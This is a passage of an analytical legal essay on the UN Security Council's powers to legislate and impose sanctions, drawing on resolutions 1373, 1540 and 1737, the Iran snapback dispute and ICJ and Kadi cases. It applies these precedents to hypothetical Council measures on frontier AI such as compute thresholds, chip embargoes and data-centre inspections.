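Opponents reply that the drafters of the Charter built the Council for particular crises. Chapter VII concerns maintaining or restoring peace, and Article 40 refers to "the parties concerned", which suggests an identifiable dispute. Benin argued similarly in the debate, describing Chapter VII as a set of tools against imminent threats to one or more states. It wanted the draft to invoke Chapter VII only for the duties in the first three paragraphs. Algeria said that the Charter clearly gives the Council no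 mandate to legislate for the international community. Yet both voted for resolution 1540. Algeria explained that the Council could act "in an exceptional manner" because no binding rules existed and the danger was urgent.

India was not on the Council and had no vote. Its representative, Mr. Nambiar, accepted that the threat was real and that time was short, but he objected to the Council's tendency to assume "new and wider powers of legislation". He said the Council would be both writing the rules and judging compliance, and asked who would monitor the monitors. He warned that this could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. He said treaties should be "multilaterally negotiated, not imposed", and that India would not accept outside norms on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction if they went against its constitution or interests.

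The obvious answer to India's point about consent is that every member consented when it joined the UN and accepted Article 25. It is harder to say how much they consented to. A state that agreed in 1945 to obey orders about wars may not have expected orders about its criminal code. Article 2(7) of the Charter protects domestic jurisdiction, but it does not settle this because it makes an exception for "enforcement measures" under Chapter VII. A critic could point out that the sponsors of resolution 1540 repeatedly said it was not about enforcement. The better reply is probably that by "enforcement" they meant coercion against governments that failed to comply, and that a danger is no longer essentially domestic once it threatens international peace.

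Pakistan, then a member of the Council, at first questioned whether the Council had any right to prescribe legislation. It argued that the risk of terrorists obtaining such weapons was real but not imminent, and so was not a threat to the peace under Article 39. It also considered the Council ill suited to oversee disarmament, because five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action. After the sponsors had revised the draft three times, Pakistan joined the other fourteen members in voting for it on 28 April, at the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004).

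Pakistan's representative, Mr. Akram, still said after the vote that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". He said the vote was consistent with this view because the resolution did not prescribe specific legislation, but left it to national action. France had similarly said that the Council would set the goals and each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. So part of the disagreement was about the word "legislate". Pakistan accepted a binding duty to pass laws for a stated purpose, but did not accept that the Council could write those laws.

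Unanimous adoption, and the Council's repeated renewal of the 1540 committee, now make it hard to argue that the Council never has the power to impose general duties of this kind. But support in 2004 came with conditions. Many speakers stressed that there was a gap in the treaties, that the threat was urgent and that the sponsors had consulted states outside the Council. The Acronym Institute suggests that the remaining distrust may have reflected dissatisfaction with the process rather than the outcome. The precedents are therefore stronger authority for a narrow emergency measure that most governments want than for a general power to make law.

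An AI resolution would meet some of these conditions more easily than others. The gap in the treaties is wider than it was for weapons, because few binding rules on frontier AI exist. But governments agree much less about the danger. In 2004 even the critics wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists, whereas governments in 2026 disagree about whether the Council should manage AI at all.

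### An AI resolution on the same model

Suppose the Council made a finding under Article 39 and adopted a resolution with the clauses below. The resolution is invented, and its compute threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) is only an example. A compute threshold is a limit on the total computation used to train a system, and floating-point operations are the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Model weights are the numbers a system learns in training, and anyone who copies them and has enough hardware can run the system.

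| Invented clause | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| States must prohibit training above 10²⁶ FLOP without a national licence. | Resolution 1540, paragraph 2: laws against weapons activity by non-state actors. | Training is generally lawful, and a number defines the regulated activity. |
| States must make developers secure their model weights. | Resolution 1540, paragraph 3: accounting for materials and protecting them physically. | A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place. |
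| States must control exports of AI chips and check who will use them. | Resolution 1540, paragraph 3: export and end-user controls. | The goods have a large civilian market and are not weapons materials. |
| States must punish people who knowingly finance unlicensed training. | Resolution 1373, paragraph 1: crimes of terrorist financing. | The underlying activity is not terrorism. |
| States must report to a Council committee within six months. | The committees under both resolutions. | Reporting would be compulsory. |
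| Governments must apply the same limits to their own AI projects. | None in either resolution. | The whole clause. |

The export clause has the clearest precedent. Resolution 1540 requires controls on exports, re-exports, transit and related finance, and an AI resolution could repeat most of this language with a different list of goods. Drawing up the list would be harder. Resolution 1540 defines "related materials" by reference to existing treaties, multilateral arrangements and national control lists. South Africa warned in 2004 that, without a specific list, states would interpret the duty in conflicting ways, and that controls on dual-use goods could affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. Controls on advanced chips could have a similar effect, since universities and hospitals may also need them.

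Developing countries would probably also object that the export clause could deny them technology for peaceful uses. India complained in 2004 that export controls had often denied technology to responsible countries with legitimate needs, and China insisted on every country's right to use dual-use technology for peaceful purposes. The UN Security Council responded in the preamble to resolution 1540, which says that non-proliferation should not hamper peaceful cooperation. A similar line in an AI resolution would help win votes, but it would also give exporters an argument for treating a doubtful sale as peaceful.

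The licensing clause goes further than either precedent. Resolution 1540 sets goals, while a fixed numerical threshold leaves governments little room to decide which projects need a licence. The Council could stay closer to that 2004 compromise by ordering states to license "the most capable" systems and letting them define the term. But states could then set thresholds so high that no project in their territory would need a licence.

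A fixed computation threshold would also be difficult to change. If developers learned to build equally dangerous systems with less computation, the Council would have to adopt a new decision to lower the threshold, and any permanent member could veto it. The same would be true of raising a threshold that had become too strict. Giving the task to a committee might not help, because if it decided by unanimity, as France promised the 1540 committee would, any of its fifteen members could block a change. The drafters could avoid the problem by making the threshold expire after two years unless the Council renewed it, so that a deadlock would end the rule rather than keep an outdated threshold in force.

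Neither resolution 1373 nor resolution 1540 makes reporting compulsory, though doing so looks like a small step. Governments also have practical reasons to resist compulsory reporting. India said in 2004 that excessive reporting under resolution 1373 and an earlier sanctions resolution had produced repetitive paperwork and large bureaucracies without matching results. Reports on AI training could also reveal commercial or military secrets, so a resolution would need confidentiality rules, which resolutions 1373 and 1540 lack.

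An AI resolution would differ most from Resolution 1540 in whom it needs to restrain. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. In the 2004 debate, the US representative explained that this means those whom the state has not authorised. The same definition in an AI resolution would cover a criminal group that trained a model on stolen chips, but arguably not a company with a government licence, and certainly not a government laboratory. The prohibition would therefore miss most of the projects that make frontier AI a concern.

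Paragraph 3 of resolution 1540 requires states to account for and protect dangerous items in production, use, storage and transport, with no exception for lawful businesses. A licensed chemical company, for example, has to keep its stocks secure under the laws its government adopts. By analogy, the Council could order states to impose security rules on licensed AI developers. It would have less precedent for telling states when they must refuse a licence.

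Neither resolution offers much of a model for limiting governments' own AI projects. South Africa objected that the draft of resolution 1540 ignored proliferation by states. Pakistan said after the vote that it would go on developing its nuclear and missile forces, and nothing in the resolution required it to stop. The Council has told particular states to end weapons programmes, but it would be new for it to impose the same limit on every government's AI research. The United Kingdom stressed in 2004 that the duties in resolution 1540 applied "without favour" to permanent members too. If limits on AI research also applied to permanent members, the United States and China would have to accept them for their own laboratories, and either could veto the resolution.

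The Council could take a milder step, such as the one Simon Cleobury of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposed in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI* (2023), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Each permanent member would promise never to use AI in the command, control and communications of its nuclear weapons, and the Council would endorse the promises in a resolution. The Council would then call on all states to keep humans responsible for decisions to use force.

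Cleobury models his proposal on two resolutions in which the Council dealt with the nuclear powers' promises not to use nuclear weapons against certain states. He suggests that his version would create some legally binding commitment and that states could agree on it fairly quickly. The claim about binding commitment is less convincing than the one about speed, because Security Council Report finds the legal effect of "endorses" and "calls upon" unclear. The proposal also covers only military use, so it would not regulate the training of commercial models.

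### Can the Council bind a company directly?

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 are addressed to states. Resolution 1373 required states to outlaw terrorist financing, and a bank that handled terrorist funds after September 2001 broke its own country's law, if that country had passed one. According to Security Council Report, the duty to comply falls on the state as a whole, including its legislature and courts. A government could not excuse itself by saying that parliament had voted down a bill to license AI developers. Brazil saw this difficulty in 2004 and asked for wording that respected the independence of national congresses.

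The Council has also made demands of private groups, such as the Taliban in Afghanistan, but it is unsettled whether those demands bind the groups, because Article 25 says that the "Members of the United Nations" agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Companies are not members either.

The International Court of Justice addressed a closely related question in its 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. The Court had to decide whether resolution 1244 of 1999, which placed Kosovo under UN administration, prohibited the people who issued the declaration from doing so. It observed that the Security Council had often made demands on actors other than states and international organisations. The Court said that whether a resolution binds such actors depends on whom the Council intended to bind, which has to be established case by case. It found that resolution 1244 did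 not prohibit the declaration.

Under the Court's approach, a resolution addressed to "all States" would be poor evidence that the Council meant to bind AI companies. The Council would have to address developers explicitly, for example by demanding that a named company stop a training run. Supporters of direct obligations could argue that the Court would probably not have looked at what the Council intended if the Council had no power to bind private actors. But the Court was considering political leaders in a territory under UN administration, and it did not explain how Article 25 would bind an ordinary business.

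Even a binding demand would achieve little by itself, because the Council has no police force or court that could fine an AI company. Governments can revoke the company's licence, cut off its electricity or prosecute its directors, so an AI resolution would work better if it placed duties on every state connected to the developer. Resolution 1373 does something similar for terrorist financing by requiring each state to regulate its own nationals and anyone in its territory. If a company from one country trained a model in a data centre in another, both governments would have to act, and the company could not escape the rules merely by moving its computers abroad.

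## Can the Council impose inspections and embargoes on one state?

The Security Council has more experience of restraining a single country than of legislating for all of them. Article 41 of the UN Charter lets it order measures short of armed force, and it has used this power to ban sales of technology to named governments, freeze the assets of people who ran weapons programmes, and order a state to stop work that other states do lawfully. It has also ordered governments to admit inspectors, which worked best in Iraq, which had just lost a war. The three main cases (Iraq, North Korea and Iran) all concerned weapons or nuclear technology, so applying these precedents to AI is an inference.

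### Iraq: inspection after a defeat

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and within days the Council banned almost all trade with it. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out in February 1991. In April the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in resolution 687, which cites Chapter VII without naming an article, and Iraq accepted them. The disarmament terms had four stages:

1. **Declaration.** Iraq had fifteen days to list its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon.
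2. **Inspection.** A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the chemical, biological and missile sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear ones. UNSCOM could add sites that Iraq had not declared.
3. **Destruction.** Iraq had to surrender its chemical and biological weapons to UNSCOM and destroy its missiles under supervision. The IAEA took custody of the nuclear material.
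4. **Monitoring.** The UN and the IAEA drew up plans for checking over the long term that Iraq did not rebuild. The Council approved the plans in October 1991, but Iraq refused to accept them until November 1993.

Under resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi oil exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed the required steps. Any permanent member could keep the ban in place by vetoing that agreement. From 1996 the Council allowed limited oil sales to pay for food and other civilian needs, and in May 2003, after the US-led invasion, it lifted the sanctions without ever agreeing that Iraq had complied.

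UNSCOM supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions. It had more trouble with biological weapons, because the same equipment can serve civilian and military purposes. Iraq told inspectors that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed, and did not admit to having produced biological weapons until 1995. UNSCOM had the plant demolished the following year. Detecting the biological weapons programme took four years, even though Iraq had been defeated and the inspectors had a legal right to go anywhere in the country.

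### North Korea: an embargo from outside

After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Council adopted resolution 1718 under Article 41. It ordered the government to abandon its nuclear weapons and to give the IAEA access to people, documents and facilities. North Korea rejected the resolution. IAEA staff monitored its main reactor site from 2007 under a separate diplomatic deal, until North Korea expelled them in 2009.

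The Council therefore relied mainly on measures that other states could carry out. It banned sales of heavy weapons, luxury goods and listed items useful for nuclear and missile programmes. States also had to freeze the funds and "economic resources" of people and companies that the Council or its sanctions committee named.

The Council made cargo inspection compulsory gradually. In 2006 it only called on states to cooperate, including by inspecting cargo. It used similar wording for Iran in 2008, and Security Council Report classes that wording as non-mandatory. In 2009 the Council called on states to inspect suspicious North Korean cargo on the high seas, but only with the consent of the state where the ship was registered. If that state refused, it had to send the ship to a port for inspection. In 2016 the Council ordered all states to inspect cargo to or from North Korea that passed through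 their territory.

In 2009 the Council also set up a panel of experts to investigate breaches. The panel needed regular renewal, which Russia vetoed in March 2024, ending 14 years of UN expert monitoring, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Kenyon (2026) points out in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* that the panel's last report had documented several Russian violations. The sanctions have no expiry date, so they remained in force without the panel's monitoring. A group of states including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States then set up a monitoring team outside the Council, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

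The embargo made the weapons programme harder to supply but did not stop it. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017.

### Iran: an order to suspend, then snapback

In July 2006 the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment, which produces fuel for reactors and, at higher levels, material for bombs. It acted under Article 40, which covers provisional measures. Iran refused, so in December the Council acted under Article 41. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, resolution 1737 requires Iran to suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing activities, with IAEA verification. Later resolutions added an arms embargo and further restrictions.

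Resolution 1737 is the closest precedent for an order to halt a training run. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid enrichment for civilian purposes, and Iran insisted that its purposes were civilian. The Council still legally required Iran, and no other state, to suspend enrichment. The Council can therefore prohibit one country from doing something that is generally lawful, though it acted against Iran after years of IAEA inquiries into undeclared nuclear work.

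In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme. The Council endorsed the agreement in resolution 2231 and lifted its earlier sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions if Iran later broke the agreement, so the negotiators created a procedure, known as snapback, that restores the old sanctions without a vote to impose them. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes how it works. A participant notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", and the old sanctions return after 30 days unless the Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto that resolution, and a member that opposes them cannot use its veto to stop their return.

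### The dispute over snapback

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure on 28 August 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), their letter cited Iran's reduction of IAEA monitoring and its stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. They had offered to extend the agreement if Iran restored the inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

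On 19 September the Council rejected a draft to continue the sanctions relief, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations. A Russian and Chinese draft to extend the relief for six months failed a week later by the same margin. Neither draft got the nine votes it needed, so the Western members did not need their vetoes. The UN Secretariat dates the return of the sanctions to 27 September. The United Kingdom dates it to 28 September, because the deadline passed in the evening in New York, which was after midnight in London.

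Russia, China and Iran argue that the three European governments had lost the right to use snapback. In a joint letter of 2 September 2025, they accused the Europeans of siding with the United States after it left the agreement in 2018, keeping national sanctions on Iran, and failing to exhaust the agreement's remedies first. The principle is reasonable, since a party that breaks an agreement should not be able to enforce it against the others. RFE/RL (2025) reports that Russia's envoy told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback".

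France replied that it had never violated the agreement. The wording of resolution 2231 also helps the Europeans, because the 30 days start when a participant notifies the Council of what it "believes" to be significant non-performance. The resolution does not require the Council to find that the participant is right or has itself complied with the agreement. The Russian objection would be stronger against the United States, which tried to trigger snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the agreement. Most Council members held that it was no longer a participant. The Europeans had not left, so they probably have the better case, but no court has decided it.

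The governments also disagree about what happened on 18 October 2025, when resolution 2231 was due to end. Russia, China and Iran say that every sanction and reporting duty lapsed that day and that the Council's consideration of the subject ended. The Europeans say that snapback had already restored the sanctions and that only the provisions suspending them expired, according to a December 2025 briefing by Security Council Report.

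The dispute then moved to the bodies that monitor the sanctions, the Council's Iran sanctions committee and its panel of experts, which snapback had also revived. Only the panel has a fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. Members could not agree on a chair for the committee, which held up appointments to all the Council's committees for 2026. The National (2026) reported that in August the ten elected members and five incoming ones called this the longest such delay in the Council's history. Russia and China also rejected eight candidates for the panel.

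In June 2026 Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the Iran sanctions in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Eleven members supported a US draft to extend the Iran sanctions panel's mandate for a year, but Russia and China vetoed it on 17 September. The mandate was due to end nine days later, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The United States then sought a new multilateral monitoring body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

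The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Council for non-compliance. The Council met to discuss the referral in October despite Russian and Chinese objections, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026). On 2 December Iran again rejected any reporting under resolution 2231 (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

By late 2026, governments were acting on incompatible views of whether the UN sanctions on Iran were in force. The United States accuses Russia of breaching the restored embargo by supplying attack helicopters to Iran in January 2026, according to VOA, the US government broadcaster. In Russia's view, there was no embargo to breach. Under snapback, no veto could block the return of sanctions, but the sanctions committee still needed an agreed chair and the panel still needed a resolution to continue.

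### The same measures applied to AI

#### Chips and chip-making equipment

A chip embargo would most closely resemble the trade bans on North Korea. The Council would list the goods and order every state to stop supplying them to the target. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives technical reasons why this might work. Frontier training needs very large amounts of computing hardware, which governments can withhold more easily than data or algorithms, since those are easy to copy. A single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

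TSMC is based in Taiwan, which is not a UN member, and Security Council Report considers it uncertain whether Council decisions bind non-members. Taiwan has applied UN sanctions against North Korea anyway, and the Council could also act through UN members that supply chip-making machines, such as the Netherlands and Japan. But an embargo would not affect chips already in the target's data centres, so a country with a large stock could keep training for years, while one just starting to build would be affected much sooner.

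Civilian use is a bigger problem for chips than for most goods on the North Korean lists. The Council faced a similar problem in Iraq, where broad trade restrictions harmed civilians. In 2002 it allowed most civilian goods and required a review only for items on a dual-use list. An AI resolution could similarly allow small orders and review large ones, but the reviewers would need to know how many small orders ended up in the same data centre.

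Chips also differ from centrifuges and missile parts in that they can be used remotely. The Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could evade controls based on hardware location by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction. An embargo on shipments alone would not prevent this, so the Council would also have to order states to stop cloud companies from renting large amounts of computing power to the target. The Board describes a system in which developers give notice of large training runs and cloud providers check the notice before granting access. This could help, although shell companies could still hide the real customer.

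#### Access to data centres

The Council could order a state to declare its large data centres and admit inspectors, as it did with weapons sites in Iraq. According to the Scientific Advisory Board, it is or soon will be possible to verify how much computing power a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes to training. Existing techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings. Inspectors could therefore enforce a limit on computation more easily than a ban on dangerous capabilities.

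The developer would also want to protect its trade secrets, and the government would want to protect its military secrets. The Board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and secure together, or monitoring devices in the hardware that reveal only agreed facts. The most optimistic estimate is that such hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic is that it is impossible. The Council could order inspections sooner if they relied on power records and staff interviews, but this evidence would be easier to falsify.

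Destroying an AI model would be less reliable than UNSCOM's destruction of missiles in Iraq. Inspectors who deleted the model's weights could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

#### Suspending a training run

The Council could model an order to suspend training on resolution 1737, naming the activity and asking a technical body to verify that it had stopped. The drafters would have to define the activity carefully. If the order covered only the main training run, the developer could keep improving the model afterwards in other ways. A broader order might shut down software that hospitals and banks use, because developers run finished models for customers on the same chips they use for training.

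Enriched uranium is physical, so inspectors with access can weigh and test it. A half-trained model is a set of files, so a developer could stop the run in one country, send the latest saved version abroad, and continue on rented machines. The suspension order would therefore need a matching duty on every other state to prevent the work from resuming in its territory.

#### Freezing a developer's assets

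Asset freezes already work against named companies. The Council would put the developer on a list, and banks in every state would have to block its accounts. The North Korean freeze covers "economic resources" as well as money, so similar wording might also reach chips the developer owns abroad and computing time it has paid for. A freeze would matter most for a company with foreign investors and suppliers, and least for a government laboratory that pays for everything in its own currency.

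A freeze could also harm the public. If a listed company's models ran services in other countries, those services might fail because nobody could lawfully pay for them. The Council commonly exempts basic expenses from asset freezes, and an AI resolution would need an exemption for essential services too.

#### Snapback for an AI agreement

Snapback is the one measure here that the United States and China might accept against themselves, because each could use it against the other. If they agreed to limit training and the Council endorsed the agreement, either government could report a serious breach, and listed restrictions would begin after 30 days unless the Council voted otherwise. The dispute over Iran suggests that the resolution should also settle who decides whether a notification is valid, provide for a default committee chair, and keep the experts in place for as long as the restrictions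 last. But each would still be giving its main rival the power to start sanctions against it.

### Why inspectors cannot enter by force

A government that defies an Article 41 order to admit inspectors breaches the Charter, but the order does not permit inspectors or foreign troops to force their way in. Forced entry would require a separate Council decision under Article 42, and any permanent member could veto it.

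In September 1991, Iraqi forces surrounded a UN inspection team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not give up documents about Iraq's nuclear programme. The inspectors were unarmed, and they left with the documents only after the Council pressed Iraq and it gave way.

In early 1998, the United States threatened a major attack unless Iraq gave inspectors unconditional access. Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *By passing the Security Council*, report that US officials relied on existing Council resolutions, while other permanent members held that none of these authorised an attack without the Council's approval. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a new agreement on access, but in December the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq for failing to cooperate, relying on a 1990 authorisation of force that predated the ceasefire. The Council has never authorised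 force against North Korea's nuclear programme or Iran's, and an AI resolution that only ordered inspections would give states no authorisation of force to cite.

Attacks can also make inspection harder. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. In November 2026 Russia, China and Iran declared that inspections could resume only once hostilities and threats of further attack had ended, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*.

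Delay would matter more in an AI inspection than it did in Baghdad in 1991, where the inspectors already had the documents and could wait. If inspectors were kept outside a data centre for four days, the developer would have enough time to copy the model's weights abroad and erase the originals.

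## What limits the Council's powers, and who enforces them?

The UN Charter limits what the Security Council may order, and lawyers have argued for several further limits. But no court has general authority to annul a Council resolution. A state or company that objected to an AI resolution would have to find a court able to hear a narrower complaint, or persuade governments not to comply. The veto gives the countries where most frontier AI developers are based much stronger protection than any of these limits or remedies.

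### The proposed limits

Article 24(2) of the Charter requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, listed in Articles 1 and 2. This is the most firmly established limit because it is in the Charter's text and even broad accounts of the Council's power include it. In 1947 the UN Secretary-General told the Council that these purposes and principles were the only limits on its powers, and the International Court of Justice cited his statement in its opinion on Namibia, *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971).

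However, the limit excludes little. Article 1 mentions justice and international law in connection with settling disputes, but not with collective measures against threats. The Council can therefore order an embargo that would otherwise breach a trade agreement. It would find it harder to justify ordering a country to hand its developer's model weights to a rival government, because Article 2 protects the sovereign equality of members and neutral custody of the weights would probably serve peace just as well.

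Hardly anyone argues that the Council could override peremptory norms by ordering states to commit genocide or torture. But lawyers disagree about which rights are peremptory and whether a court may test a resolution against them. Both questions came up when Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN sanctions list, sued in the European Union's courts. In 2005 the lower court held that it could review the resolutions for breaches of peremptory norms, and it considered Kadi's rights to a hearing and to property on that basis. On appeal, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom objected that neither right could be peremptory because both have exceptions, according to the European Court of Justice (*ECJ Decision in Kadi*, 2008).

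They had the better argument on that point. In an AI resolution, this limit would rule out an order to torture engineers for their passwords, but not an asset freeze, an embargo or a cap on training. The peremptory ban on force would also not stop the Council from authorising air strikes on a data centre, because the ban has always had an exception for force that the Council authorises.

Human rights could rule out more measures, but their legal effect on the Council is less certain. Article 1 makes promoting them one of the UN's purposes, so the European Commission argued in Kadi's case that a resolution violating them might exceed the Council's powers and bind no one. It added that a court outside the UN could reach that conclusion only if the violation was "particularly flagrant and glaring". The opposing argument is that Article 103 puts Charter obligations above those in all other treaties,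 including human rights treaties. If human rights do limit the Council, it could not order governments to imprison AI researchers without trial. A ban on publishing dangerous training methods would be easier to defend, since human rights treaties allow some restrictions on speech for national security.

Proportionality is the least settled limit. Article 42 allows such military action "as may be necessary", but Article 41 has no similar condition for sanctions. Supporters of a general proportionality rule infer it from Article 42 and from human rights law. Such a rule would probably prohibit a total trade embargo on a country in response to one company's refusal of an inspection. When the Council eased trade restrictions on Iraq in 2002, it showed that it can take civilian harm into account, but not that it thought the law required it to.

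The Charter requires good faith, but this duty is hard to enforce. Article 2 requires members to fulfil their obligations in good faith, and its opening words apply the same principles to the UN itself. A government would clearly violate this duty if it knowingly gave the Council false intelligence about a rival's training run. It would be much harder to prove that the Council as a whole had acted in bad faith, because its fifteen members vote for different reasons and do not have to disclose them.

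### Why domestic jurisdiction does not block enforcement

A state cannot use Article 2(7) as a defence against a Chapter VII embargo or inspection order, because the article makes an exception for enforcement measures. Without that exception, a government could defeat any sanctions by calling its army, weapons factory or data centre an internal affair.

The exception in Article 2(7) may not cover a binding duty imposed outside Chapter VII, such as the reporting duty that the International Court of Justice's view of Article 25 might allow. A state could then invoke Article 2(7) against the duty, and the Council's supporters would have to reply that a matter is no longer essentially domestic once it endangers other countries. That reply is plausible, but the Council could avoid the argument by using Chapter VII.

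### The International Court of Justice

#### Namibia

South Africa had governed Namibia under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence there illegal. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences this had for other states. France and South Africa objected that the Assembly had exceeded its powers.

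The International Court of Justice replied that it "does not possess powers of judicial review or appeal" over decisions of UN organs. But because governments had raised the objections, the judges considered them and concluded that the Council had acted in accordance with the Charter and that its decisions were binding. So a state cannot ask the Court to annul a resolution, but the Court may examine a resolution's validity if it needs to do so to answer another question.

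In *Separate Opinion of Judge Onyeama*, Charles Onyeama (1971) agreed that South Africa's presence was illegal but disagreed with how the Court handled its competence to consider the validity of UN resolutions. The Court's opinion was also only advisory, and according to Security Council Report, members of a Council sub-committee on Namibia continued to disagree about whether to follow its conclusion on binding decisions. Since the Court found nothing wrong with the resolutions, it did not have to say what would happen if one were unlawful.

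#### Lockerbie

The Court came closer to a direct conflict in 1992. British and American prosecutors had charged two Libyans with the Lockerbie bombing, and their governments demanded that Libya surrender them. Libya relied on the 1971 Montreal Convention, which lets a state submit such a case to its own prosecutors instead of extraditing the suspects. Libya said that it had begun an inquiry and that its law prohibited extraditing Libyans.

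On 3 March 1992 Libya sued the United Kingdom and the United States at the International Court of Justice and asked for temporary orders to stop them from coercing it. According to the Court's *Questions of Interpretation and Application of the 1971 Montreal Convention* (1992), the United Kingdom objected that the request was designed "to fetter the Security Council". The hearings ended on 28 March, and three days later the Council adopted resolution 748, which required Libya to comply with the demands and imposed sanctions on it.

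In its *Order of 14 April 1992* (1992), the International Court of Justice refused Libya's request by 11 votes to 5. *The Court decides not to exercise its power to indicate provisional measures* (1992) reports the same result in the parallel case against the United States. The majority reasoned that Article 25 obliged the parties to carry out the Council's decisions, apparently including resolution 748, and that under Article 103 this duty prevailed over the Montreal Convention.

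Thomas Franck, an American international lawyer, argued that the majority had implicitly claimed a right of judicial review, because the judges treated the resolution as valid instead of declaring that they could never question it. His inference is reasonable, but the majority said it was not definitively deciding the resolution's legal effect. In 1998 the Court held that it could hear Libya's case, but the parties ended the proceedings in 2003 before it ruled on the resolution.

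The Lockerbie case suggests that a state facing AI controls would struggle to challenge them in the Court. Suppose a trade treaty gave the state a right to buy advanced chips and let it sue its supplier's government there. The Council could order an embargo while the case was pending, and Article 103 would probably defeat the claim. Without such a treaty, or some other consent to the Court's jurisdiction, the state could not bring the case at all.

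Governments put more pressure on the Council over Libya than the Court did. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity, which represented most African states, decided that its members would stop applying the sanctions from September unless the United States and the United Kingdom accepted a trial in a neutral country. In August the two governments proposed a Scottish court in the Netherlands. Other pressures also contributed, so the African decision may not have been decisive.

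States that refuse to comply could cite the Namibia opinion to argue that an unlawful decision does not bind them. The opinion describes members' duty to obey as covering decisions that the Council takes in accordance with the Charter. But if every government could decide for itself whether a decision was lawful, a government under sanctions would have reason to declare them unlawful.

#### Bosnia

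In 1991 the Council imposed an arms embargo on the whole of Yugoslavia. After the country broke up, the embargo still applied to Bosnia, whose Serb opponents already had much of the Yugoslav army's equipment. Bosnia sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia under the Genocide Convention in 1993 and argued that the embargo denied it the means to defend its people against genocide.

Elihu Lauterpacht (1993), in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Lauterpacht*, reasoned that Article 103 lets Council decisions prevail over treaties but not over a peremptory norm. Bosnia had appointed him to the Court for this case, as a party may do if none of the judges is its national. He suggested that the embargo might have ceased to bind UN members if it had begun to make them unwitting accomplices to genocide. He said the Council should consider this possibility, but he did not declare the embargo void. He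 also accepted that the Court could not replace the Council's judgment on whether a threat to the peace existed.

The majority did not adopt his reasoning. The Court could give temporary orders only to the two parties, and neither of them could lift a UN embargo. Lawyers can therefore cite his opinion, but it does not bind any court. His argument would also apply to few AI measures. A chip embargo might leave a country with weaker cyber defences than its enemy, but a military disadvantage does not violate a peremptory norm. The argument would become serious only if the embargo helped someone commit genocide or a similar crime.

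### The Kadi judgments

The Council's sanctions committee listed Kadi in October 2001 as an associate of Osama bin Laden, after a request from the United States. The EU then froze his assets under its own regulation, without showing him any evidence. He asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation as it applied to him, and they did so on 3 September 2008.

The European Court of Justice held that it could not review the Council's resolution but could fully review the EU regulation implementing it. The judges stressed that annulling the regulation would not challenge the resolution's primacy in international law. They accepted that the EU need not warn people before freezing their assets, because a warning would let them move the money. But the EU had to give them its reasons as soon as possible afterwards, which it never did. This violated Kadi's rights to a hearing and to an effective remedy,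 and made the restriction of his property unjustified.

The EU argued that Kadi could ask the UN committee to remove him from the list. The judges did not think this was an adequate substitute for a court, because any member of the committee could block his removal. They still left the freeze in place for up to three months, so that the EU could correct its procedure before Kadi moved his assets.

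The Commission then obtained a summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, and kept him on the EU list. He sued again. The UN removed him from its list in 2012, but the case continued, and the EU's highest court dismissed the appeals against him in July 2013. According to the judgment, the authority has to prove its allegations if the listed person contests them, though one detailed and substantiated reason can be enough to justify the listing. Four of the five reasons against Kadi were detailed enough for him to answer, but the authorities had produced no evidence to support them against his rebuttals. The fifth, about firms in Albania, was too vague.

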